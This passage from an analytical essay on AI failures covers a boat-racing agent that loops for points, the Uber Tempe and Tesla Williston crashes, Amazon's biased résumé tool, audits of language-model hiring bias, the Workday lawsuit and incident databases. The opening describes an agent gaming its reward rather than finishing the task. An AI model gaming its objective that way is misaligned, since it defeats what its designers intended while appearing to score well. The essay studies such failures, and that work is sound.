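OpenAI could have prevented the looping by rewarding the agent for finishing and not for hitting targets. In the invented example, circling the lagoon would then earn nothing, any bonus for finishing would make that the best policy, and discounting would favour finishing early. An untrained agent might rarely reach the finish by chance, so it would probably also need a reward for progress. The 1999 theorem gives a way to add one without making it worthwhile to go in circles. A progress reward would have required tracking the boat's position, which may have been more work than reading the score.

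Krcah's second attempt at measuring jumps is a reason to be careful with any new reward, including this one. Before OpenAI put the game in its benchmark, someone should have watched a trained agent play a few complete games to check whether it finished the race.

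## Uber's fatal self-driving test in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the car did not brake hard. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down while her phone streamed a television show. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors, though their evidence suggests that Uber had more chances to prevent the death than she did.

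### The car, the road and the operator's job

The independent US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, tracked objects around the car. The system worked only on routes that Uber had mapped, where it did all the driving. The operator had to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and step in when necessary.

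That evening the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Signs told pedestrians not to cross there, but decorative brickwork on the central reservation looked like a path. The city replaced the brickwork with rocks after the crash.

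### The last six seconds

The table shows how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. "Other" means an object it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
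| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer do so, and it began a one-second delay on braking. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

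### How the software lost track of her movement

To calculate speed from position, a computer needs at least two measurements taken at different times. Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's lane, and 4.6 metres from it one second later. Her speed is 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, so she should reach the lane in a little over three more seconds.

Uber's software used an object's earlier positions only while the object's classification stayed the same. Whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software treated her as a new object with no history. It then had only one position and no speed for her, so it predicted that she would stay where she was.

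Even when a label lasted long enough to provide a history, a different assumption led the software to predict Herzberg's path wrongly. The software assigned a goal to most kinds of object, but not to those labelled "other". For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along the lane. The software therefore predicted that Herzberg would move up the left lane beside the car, although she was walking across it.

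Uber also hadn't designed the software to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB report is not entirely clear about the effect of this choice. According to one passage, the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. According to another, it could identify pedestrians in such places, and might predict that they would cross if it tracked them continuously as pedestrians. If the second passage is right, a goal for jaywalkers would not have helped while the software classified her as a bicycle. Keeping her earlier positions could have helped however the software classified her.

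Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers, but its software made little provision for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators had also practised for this with motorised dummies in Uber's training course.

The NTSB's report doesn't describe the classifier's training data, so readers can't tell from it whether a distribution shift or a shortcut caused the wrong labels. The software lost her tracking history because Uber had designed it to work that way.

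### The delay before hard braking

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that didn't exist. They therefore defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began, although Uber was relying on her to act.

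After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gently, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what earlier braking could have achieved. They put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg at 1.2 seconds. Under constant braking, speed follows the formula

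*v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*

where *u* is the starting speed, *a* the deceleration and *d* the distance covered. The estimates in the table assume that braking started at that moment from 43.2 mph. They also allow for the time the braking takes to build up, except in the last row.

| Braking | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits in March 2018) | About 35 mph |
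| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash) | About 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately (roughly what police tests showed the car could do) | Stops just short of her |

Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself. At the rate Uber's system originally built up braking force, a full second of braking would have slowed the car by only about 6 mph. Real brakes also take a moment to respond, so the last row of the table is optimistic. However, even a small loss of speed would have given Herzberg slightly longer to get out of the way, which the table does not account for. People who assume the car would have stopped without the delay blame the delay too much, because the software had already wasted more than four seconds by the time it began.

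Uber later removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions after relabeling it, and added crossing outside a crosswalk to the possible goals for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, and the result can't show which change mattered most. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

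### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warned the driver of a collision and braked automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. This system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both used radar on the same frequencies, so each one's signals might have interfered with the other's, and the brakes could not prioritize one system if both sent commands.

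Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its own warning and braking system active, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 simulations because slowing down gave her time to pass in front of it. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

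Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo said the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. However, a test by Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, gives the result some independent support. Thatcham drove the same model on a closed course at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

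Uber and Volvo solved the technical conflict between their systems after the crash. Uber changed its radars' frequency, and the two companies set rules for which system's braking command would take priority. The two systems could therefore run together, and the conflict was a reason to do more work before testing on public roads.

### The operator and the company

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

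Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test equipment. The tablet recorded no such activity. Streaming records showed that her account played a television show throughout the trip.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. This estimate appears cautious. It assumes full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before the original impact because the car needed that long to stop, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so the driver could have braked later and still stopped in time. Police helped rule out darkness as an excuse by driving the car slowly towards an officer dressed in clothes similar to Herzberg's. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, though he presumably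 knew that somebody would be there.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made taking notes easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the spare staff to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

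Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, usually only after somebody reported a problem. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's video before the crash. Because Uber checked so little video, managers should have concluded from the 18 cases that phone use was common and that a written ban was not enough.

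Uber's self-driving group had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, and federal safety reports were voluntary. By late 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one, although California alone had issued test permits to 62.

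### The probable cause and the guilty plea

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
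- Uber's "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood)
- the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

It attributed all three of Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture".

There are good reasons to put Vasquez first among the causes. She had one central task, the company had trained her for it, and she broke a rule she knew. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. The NTSB also says it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

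Readers are likely to understand "probable cause" as blame, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the software's failure to recognise a woman in the road. Uber had designed a system that held back its own braking and relied on one operator, having removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking. The NTSB itself wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the report but added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable" and saying that only its exact time and place were unpredictable. If he was right, Uber could have expected some operator to be looking away when the software failed.

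Naming Vasquez first is therefore fair in the sense that she missed the last chance to prevent the crash, but it does little to show how to prevent another. A second operator, regular video checks or automatic braking would have protected people near all of Uber's test cars, whereas a more attentive operator would have protected only those near one car.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement (Newsday, 2023). According to KTNV, the original charge carried a prison sentence of at least a year, and the agreement would reduce the new conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed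 her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much of the responsibility was hers.

### The Tesla crash at Williston, 2016

Yampolskiy's list includes a fatal self-driving car crash from 2016, presumably the one near Williston, Florida, on 7 May. The car was a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which kept it in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road at all times. The car was therefore not self-driving, although its owner could easily use it as if it were.

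The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how a truck turned left across the Tesla's path. The Tesla went under the truck's trailer at 74 mph, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, but neither the Tesla's driver nor its software braked. Tesla had not designed the automatic braking to detect vehicles crossing the car's path, and few cars of the time could reliably do so. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found no defect.

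In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, where traffic doesn't normally cross. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions, but the software let the driver use Autopilot there, as it had on an undivided road earlier in the trip. The software distinguished between the two roads, since it imposed a lower maximum speed on the undivided one. Tesla could have used the same information to prevent drivers from switching on Autopilot where its manual advised against it.

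The check on the driver's attention was also weak. The car measured the turning force of hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where a driver is looking. In 37 minutes of Autopilot driving, it detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. Above 45 mph, the first warning appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. The driver got seven visual warnings, six of which led to a chime, and he could stop the warnings each time by briefly touching the wheel.

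In the Tesla crash, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way as the probable cause, "combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design had contributed because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system against Tesla's guidance. This finding emphasizes the automation's design more than the Tempe statement does, even though Uber's system, unlike Tesla's, had failed at a task it was built to do.

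In September 2016 Tesla shortened some of the delays before a warning and made automatic steering unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. But with no vehicle ahead, a driver could still travel above 45 mph for two minutes without touching the wheel, which is almost two and a half miles at 74 mph. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

Another Tesla drove under a truck's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB again found that a truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had relied too much on automation. It also criticised Tesla for failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

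### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is the decline in a human supervisor's attention when an automated system usually works. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aircraft accidents, industrial simulations and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice the failures that remain. The combination may still be safer overall.

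Experience is unlikely to teach an operator to stop looking away, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an operator has to intervene in an emergency once in every 10,000 trips, and looks away 34 per cent of the time, as Vasquez did. Over 73 trips, the chance that an emergency happens while she is looking away is about 73/10,000 × 0.34, or 1 in 400. She will almost certainly conclude that looking away is harmless. But if all the operators behave like this over 50,000 trips, the company should expect five emergencies, with the operator looking away in one or two of them. The company can therefore see a risk in its combined records that a single operator has almost no chance of learning about from experience.

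The term fits Williston well, because the car had steered itself successfully for most of the trip and the driver barely touched the wheel. It may not fully explain Vasquez's behaviour, because streaming a television show is a deliberate choice and people also use phones in cars that have no automation. The investigators' report does not compare that night with her early trips, so it cannot show that her attention had declined. Investigators did establish that the automation allowed her to look away for as long as 26.5 seconds without incident on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

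When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a camera that tracked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Tracking the driver's gaze checks attention much more directly than measuring the force on a steering wheel.

### Driverless cars and driver assistance since 2018

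Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, but other companies went on to run taxis with no one in the driver's seat. This avoids the risk of a complacent operator, but the software then has to handle every emergency.

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. As in Tempe, the software responded correctly for the situation it had wrongly identified. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

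The results from Waymo, the largest American operator, are much better. In 2025 the company's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison depends on estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. The distance is also too short for a useful comparison of deaths, because American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over that distance.

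Waymo's cars have also shown faults. The company recalled its software in December 2025 after some of its cars passed school buses that had stopped for children. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. If this is accurate, the car braked hard even though it could not avoid the collision, which Uber's system had been designed not to do.

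The faults in the Williston crash have persisted longer. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse, and four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the recall's software update had solved the problem. In October 2025 the agency began investigating reports that Teslas using a more advanced driver-assistance system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

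### Keeping the automatic braking on

Uber could most probably have prevented Herzberg's death by delaying its road tests until the Volvo's automatic braking could run alongside its own system. Both the simulation and the closed-course test support this, and the companies later showed that the two systems could run together. The Volvo's braking would not have depended on Uber's software recognising her or on Vasquez looking up. Because the evidence is strong but not conclusive, Uber should also have kept the second operator, which would only have meant running fewer of the extra cars it wanted.

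Of the changes that might have prevented the Williston crash, the best supported is for Tesla to block Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. The driver would then have had to steer, and would probably have been watching the road when the truck turned.

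## Amazon's experimental hiring tool, reported in 2018

Between 2014 and early 2017, Amazon tried to build software to pick the best job candidates from their résumés. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that the software gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's" and often recommended unqualified people. The public record of the tool is essentially this one article, which relies on unnamed sources, whereas investigators of the Uber crash had the car's own data. The likely mechanism is easy to reproduce with invented résumés, but Amazon has never published the details needed to tell whether its models worked that way.

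### What the sources told Reuters

Five people familiar with the project told Dastin about a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people and aimed to build software that could search the web for people worth recruiting. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. One source said that people at Amazon wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those.

The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised the tool was not treating men and women equally for software jobs and other technical posts. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to common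 skills such as programming languages. One source said it favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the sources said the programs could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The results were also almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source said Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles, and another said a new team was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

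Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both accounts could be true if Amazon meant that recruiters used the tool to find people but not to assess them.

### How a word gets a negative weight

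A company that wants software to find good employees needs examples to train it on, and its own past hiring decisions are a convenient source. It can label the people it hired as good candidates and those it rejected as bad ones. The software then learns to predict what recruiters did, including any mistakes they made consistently. Using hiring decisions to stand for candidate quality is the same kind of substitution as using rearrest to stand for crime in the COMPAS data.

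Suppose 800 men and 200 women, equally well qualified, applied for a job in the past. Recruiters hired 180 of the men (22.5 per cent) and 20 of the women (10 per cent). A simple program gives each word a weight:

weight = ln(share of hired résumés with the word / share of rejected résumés with the word)

To score a new résumé, the program starts with the overall odds of being hired, 200 to 800, and adjusts them for each word it finds. In the example, 20 per cent of the women's résumés contain "women's" and 10 per cent name a women's college. Softball appears on 30 per cent of the women's résumés and 5 per cent of the men's, and "executed" on 20 per cent of the women's and 40 per cent of the men's. Within each sex, the words are not correlated with being hired.

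| Word | Hired résumés with it | Rejected résumés with it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women's" | 4 of 200 (2%) | 36 of 800 (4.5%) | −0.81 |
| Name of a women's college | 2 of 200 (1%) | 18 of 800 (2.25%) | −0.81 |
| "Softball" | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 85 of 800 (10.6%) | −0.35 |
| "Executed" | 76 of 200 (38%) | 284 of 800 (35.5%) | +0.07 |

The program never receives a candidate's sex, but the word "women's" alone lowers the estimated chance of being hired from 20 to 10 per cent. A candidate with the first three words gets 3.4 per cent. This is lower than the 10 per cent of women the recruiters hired, because the program counts three signs of a candidate's sex as separate facts.

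If engineers delete "women's", this candidate's estimate rises to 7.3 per cent, still far below 20, because the college and softball also lower it. Finding every such word would be difficult. "Executed" has a tiny weight, but if 50 verbs followed the same pattern, the average man's résumé would contain 20 of them and the average woman's 10, which would roughly double his odds relative to hers. A program that fits all the weights together would double-count less, but when engineers delete a word and retrain it, related words can take over the deleted word's weight.

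Changing how much each past decision counts works better in this example. If each hired woman counts as 2.25 people and each rejected woman as about 0.86, women's hiring rate in the data rises to 22.5 per cent, the same as men's, and all four weights become zero. The engineers would need to know each past applicant's sex, and they would have to be right that the men and women were equally qualified.

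A shortage of women among the applicants would not produce these weights by itself. If the recruiters had hired 20 per cent of each sex, "women's" would appear on 4 per cent of both hired and rejected résumés, and its weight would be zero. Dastin attributes the bias to most of the résumés coming from men, which would be enough if the models simply looked for people who resembled past candidates. Goodman, in the ACLU article *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, similarly explains that the tool matched applicants' résumés to those of the existing workforce. But Dastin doesn't report what outcome the models learned to predict, so it is unclear which of these explanations is right.

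### How far the evidence goes

The article is good evidence that Amazon built the tool, found a bias against some women's résumés and gave up on the project. Five people described the project, and Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems instead of denying them. Some details are less well supported, such as the preference for "executed" and "captured", which came from one person. Nobody has published a model, any training data or an error rate, so the size of the penalty is unknown. There is no evidence that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

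Popular retellings often go beyond what Dastin reported. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* said the tool "was rejecting women candidates", but Dastin reported only scores and recommendations. Silicon Republic's *It turns out Amazon's AI hiring tool discriminated against women* (2018) described the five sources as machine-learning specialists who had worked on the algorithms, but Dastin said only that they were familiar with the effort. Duffy (2025), in *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech*, dated Amazon's decision to 2018, when the story came out, and mentioned only bias as a reason.

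Bias may not have been the main reason Amazon shut the tool down. Dastin's sources linked the shutdown to results that were almost random, and a tool that couldn't identify qualified people would have been useless even if it had treated men and women equally. The number of terms may have contributed to the randomness. If none of 50,000 terms had a real connection with hiring, about 2,500 would still appear to have one by the usual 5 per cent standard of statistical significance. Random results don't rule out a consistent bias, because a score can be almost unrelated to ability and still fall whenever a certain word appears.

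### Audits of language models as recruiters

Outsiders can test the language models that companies may now use to screen résumés, which was never possible with Amazon's tool. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method that economists use to study human employers. They wrote pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, one more common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. They showed 14 models one profile at a time, along with a real advertisement for an entry-level job, and asked whether to call the candidate for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

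Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the result. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. They also tested 13 of the models on men's and women's names. The table shows some of the results.

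| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Male minus female (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white candidates or men. Nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for testing many models. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the older bias. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older bias comes from a single model.

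The audit has two limits that matter for a tool like Amazon's. The model could answer only yes or no, so when both candidates in a pair got the same answer, the audit couldn't show which one the model would have ranked higher. A slight preference could matter much more when a recruiter sees only the top five of 100. The profiles in each pair also differed only in the name. A model that marked down mentions of softball would have marked down both candidates equally, and the audit would have found no bias.

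The wording of job advertisements may matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Advertisements with "agentic" language, which stresses assertiveness and independence, lowered the models' scores for female candidates, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.309. In its simplest form, this measure is the share of comparisons that go one way minus the share that go the other, so 0.309 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35. Language that hinted at excluding some groups lowered scores for non-white candidates much more, with correlations of 0.646 to 0.758, or splits of about 82 to 18 and 88 to 12. But most of the effect came from labels that explicitly stated a candidate's demographic group, which résumés often leave out.

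The two audits seem to disagree about women, but they used different models, different signals of a candidate's sex and different kinds of answer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that such choices can affect the result about as much as demographic bias does. A company therefore can't assume that a reassuring audit of a language model applies to its own hiring software.

### Mobley v. Workday

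An American lawsuit may test how commercial screening software treats real applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Duffy reports that one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after Mobley applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates or makes hiring decisions.

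In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. She let Mobley argue disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Such a claim could cover the softball problem, which a name-swapping audit would miss. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of employers who had plausibly handed it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

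In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that this required only plausible allegations, and that its only effect was a notice inviting people to join. The order did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined.

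In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring further claims on behalf of classes of applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, they argue that Workday's tools rely on historical hiring data, much as Amazon's did. They also say that rejection rates for Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and that rates for women were more than 15 away.

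Those numbers make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the disadvantage was. Suppose employers reject about 90 per cent of applicants. A difference of 18 standard deviations would then be a gap in rejection rates of about 11 percentage points if each of two groups had 5,000 people, but only about 1 point if each had 500,000. Neither gap would show that the software was the cause, because employers also make their own decisions.

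Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The case concerns three features, which compare a candidate's skills with a job posting, rate how well an application fits, and find past applicants for new jobs. Workday says two companies built them with different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data lacked it, and gave no opinion on causation.

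Workday adds that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would be whether the gap between groups is wider at employers that use the features than at similar employers that don't. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

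### Testing before recruiters saw the scores

Even without the bias, Amazon's tool was an AI failure under the wide definition, because it was meant to find the best candidates and often recommended unqualified ones. The best-supported change is that Amazon should have withheld the recommendations from recruiters until the tool passed a test on past résumés. Engineers could have removed the word "women's" from résumés to see whether their star ratings changed, and compared the scores of equally qualified men and women to detect the effects of other words. Experienced recruiters could have judged a sample of the top-rated candidates without seeing their names or scores.

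Amazon could have done this, since it had found the bias itself by 2015. Dastin doesn't report whether recruiters saw the recommendations before or after then. The test would have kept a biased and nearly random ranking away from recruiters deciding whom to approach, though it would not have made the tool work. Fixing the ranking would probably have required better labels than past hiring decisions, if those were the labels Amazon used.

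## What larger collections of incidents show

Larger collections of incidents cover many more products and kinds of failure than the eight cases. The AI Incident Database alone held 1,505 incidents in June 2026. These collections still can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many systems are in use. They also rely mostly on news reports, which seldom establish a technical cause. Engineers' fault reports explain causes much better but tend to leave out systems that did harm while working as designed.

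### The claim that failures rise exponentially

In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that their timeline had "an exponential trend", and they expected failures to become more frequent and more serious. Scott and Yampolskiy made the same claim about the longer 2018 list. The original sixteen entries do cluster near the end of the timeline.

| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1959 to 1983 | 3 |
| 1984 to 2009 | 0 |
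| 2010 to 2014 | 3 |
| 2015 | 4 |
| 2016, to October | 6 |

AI systems kept failing during the 26 years in the second row. For example, the simulated bicycle rode in circles in 1998, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention in their text but leave off the timeline. Most of their links for 2015 and 2016 lead to news articles that were recent, and so easy to find, when they were writing. Anyone who compiled a list this way would find failures rising even if the true number had stayed the same.

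The list includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, which adds to the difficulty because it counts kinds of failure rather than incidents. That number grows whenever people put AI to a new use, and it depends on how finely whoever compiles the list divides the kinds.

Even a list that included repeats would mix several quantities:

listed failures = systems in use × failures per system × share reported × share the compiler finds and includes

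Suppose the number of systems triples over some period, each system fails half as often, the press reports twice the share of failures, and whoever compiles the list of incidents finds twice the share of those reports. The list grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 6, even though each system has become more reliable.

The evidence that failures have become more serious is also weak. The timeline entry with the greatest potential for harm is probably from 1983, when a nuclear warning system falsely reported an attack. The number of failures has very likely grown since 2010, because people use far more AI systems, but the timeline can't show that the growth is exponential or that the systems have become more prone to fail.

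### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of use. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) cites aviation as a model. Airlines know how far they carry people, so analysts could calculate that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI in general. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) warns that incident data can't give the probability of a failure, because the number of deployed systems is unknown and some incidents go unreported.

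The right measure of use also differs between systems. It might be miles driven for a self-driving car, photos of people for a photo tagger, and defendants assessed for a risk score, so no single denominator would suit a collection that contains all three.

Counting failures is also hard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against many families. The database lists this as one incident, but a separate entry for each family would also have been reasonable.

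### Coding Tay by hand

A count of incidents reveals little about their causes unless someone also classifies the incidents. Scott and Yampolskiy proposed coding each failure on four scales: its consequences, agency, preventability, and the stage at which the fault entered the product. Consequences may be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and may affect individuals, corporations or communities. Agency runs from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious. Preventability has four grades, and the stages run from the product's original concept to its decommissioning.

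The table shows their codes for Microsoft's Tay, with alternatives that another coder could defend.

| Scale | Scott and Yampolskiy's code | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Social, for a community | Emotional, for the people Tay abused |
| Agency | Accidental | Negligent or malicious |
| Preventability | Preventable with some difficulty | Trivially preventable |
| Stage | Concept or design | Testing |

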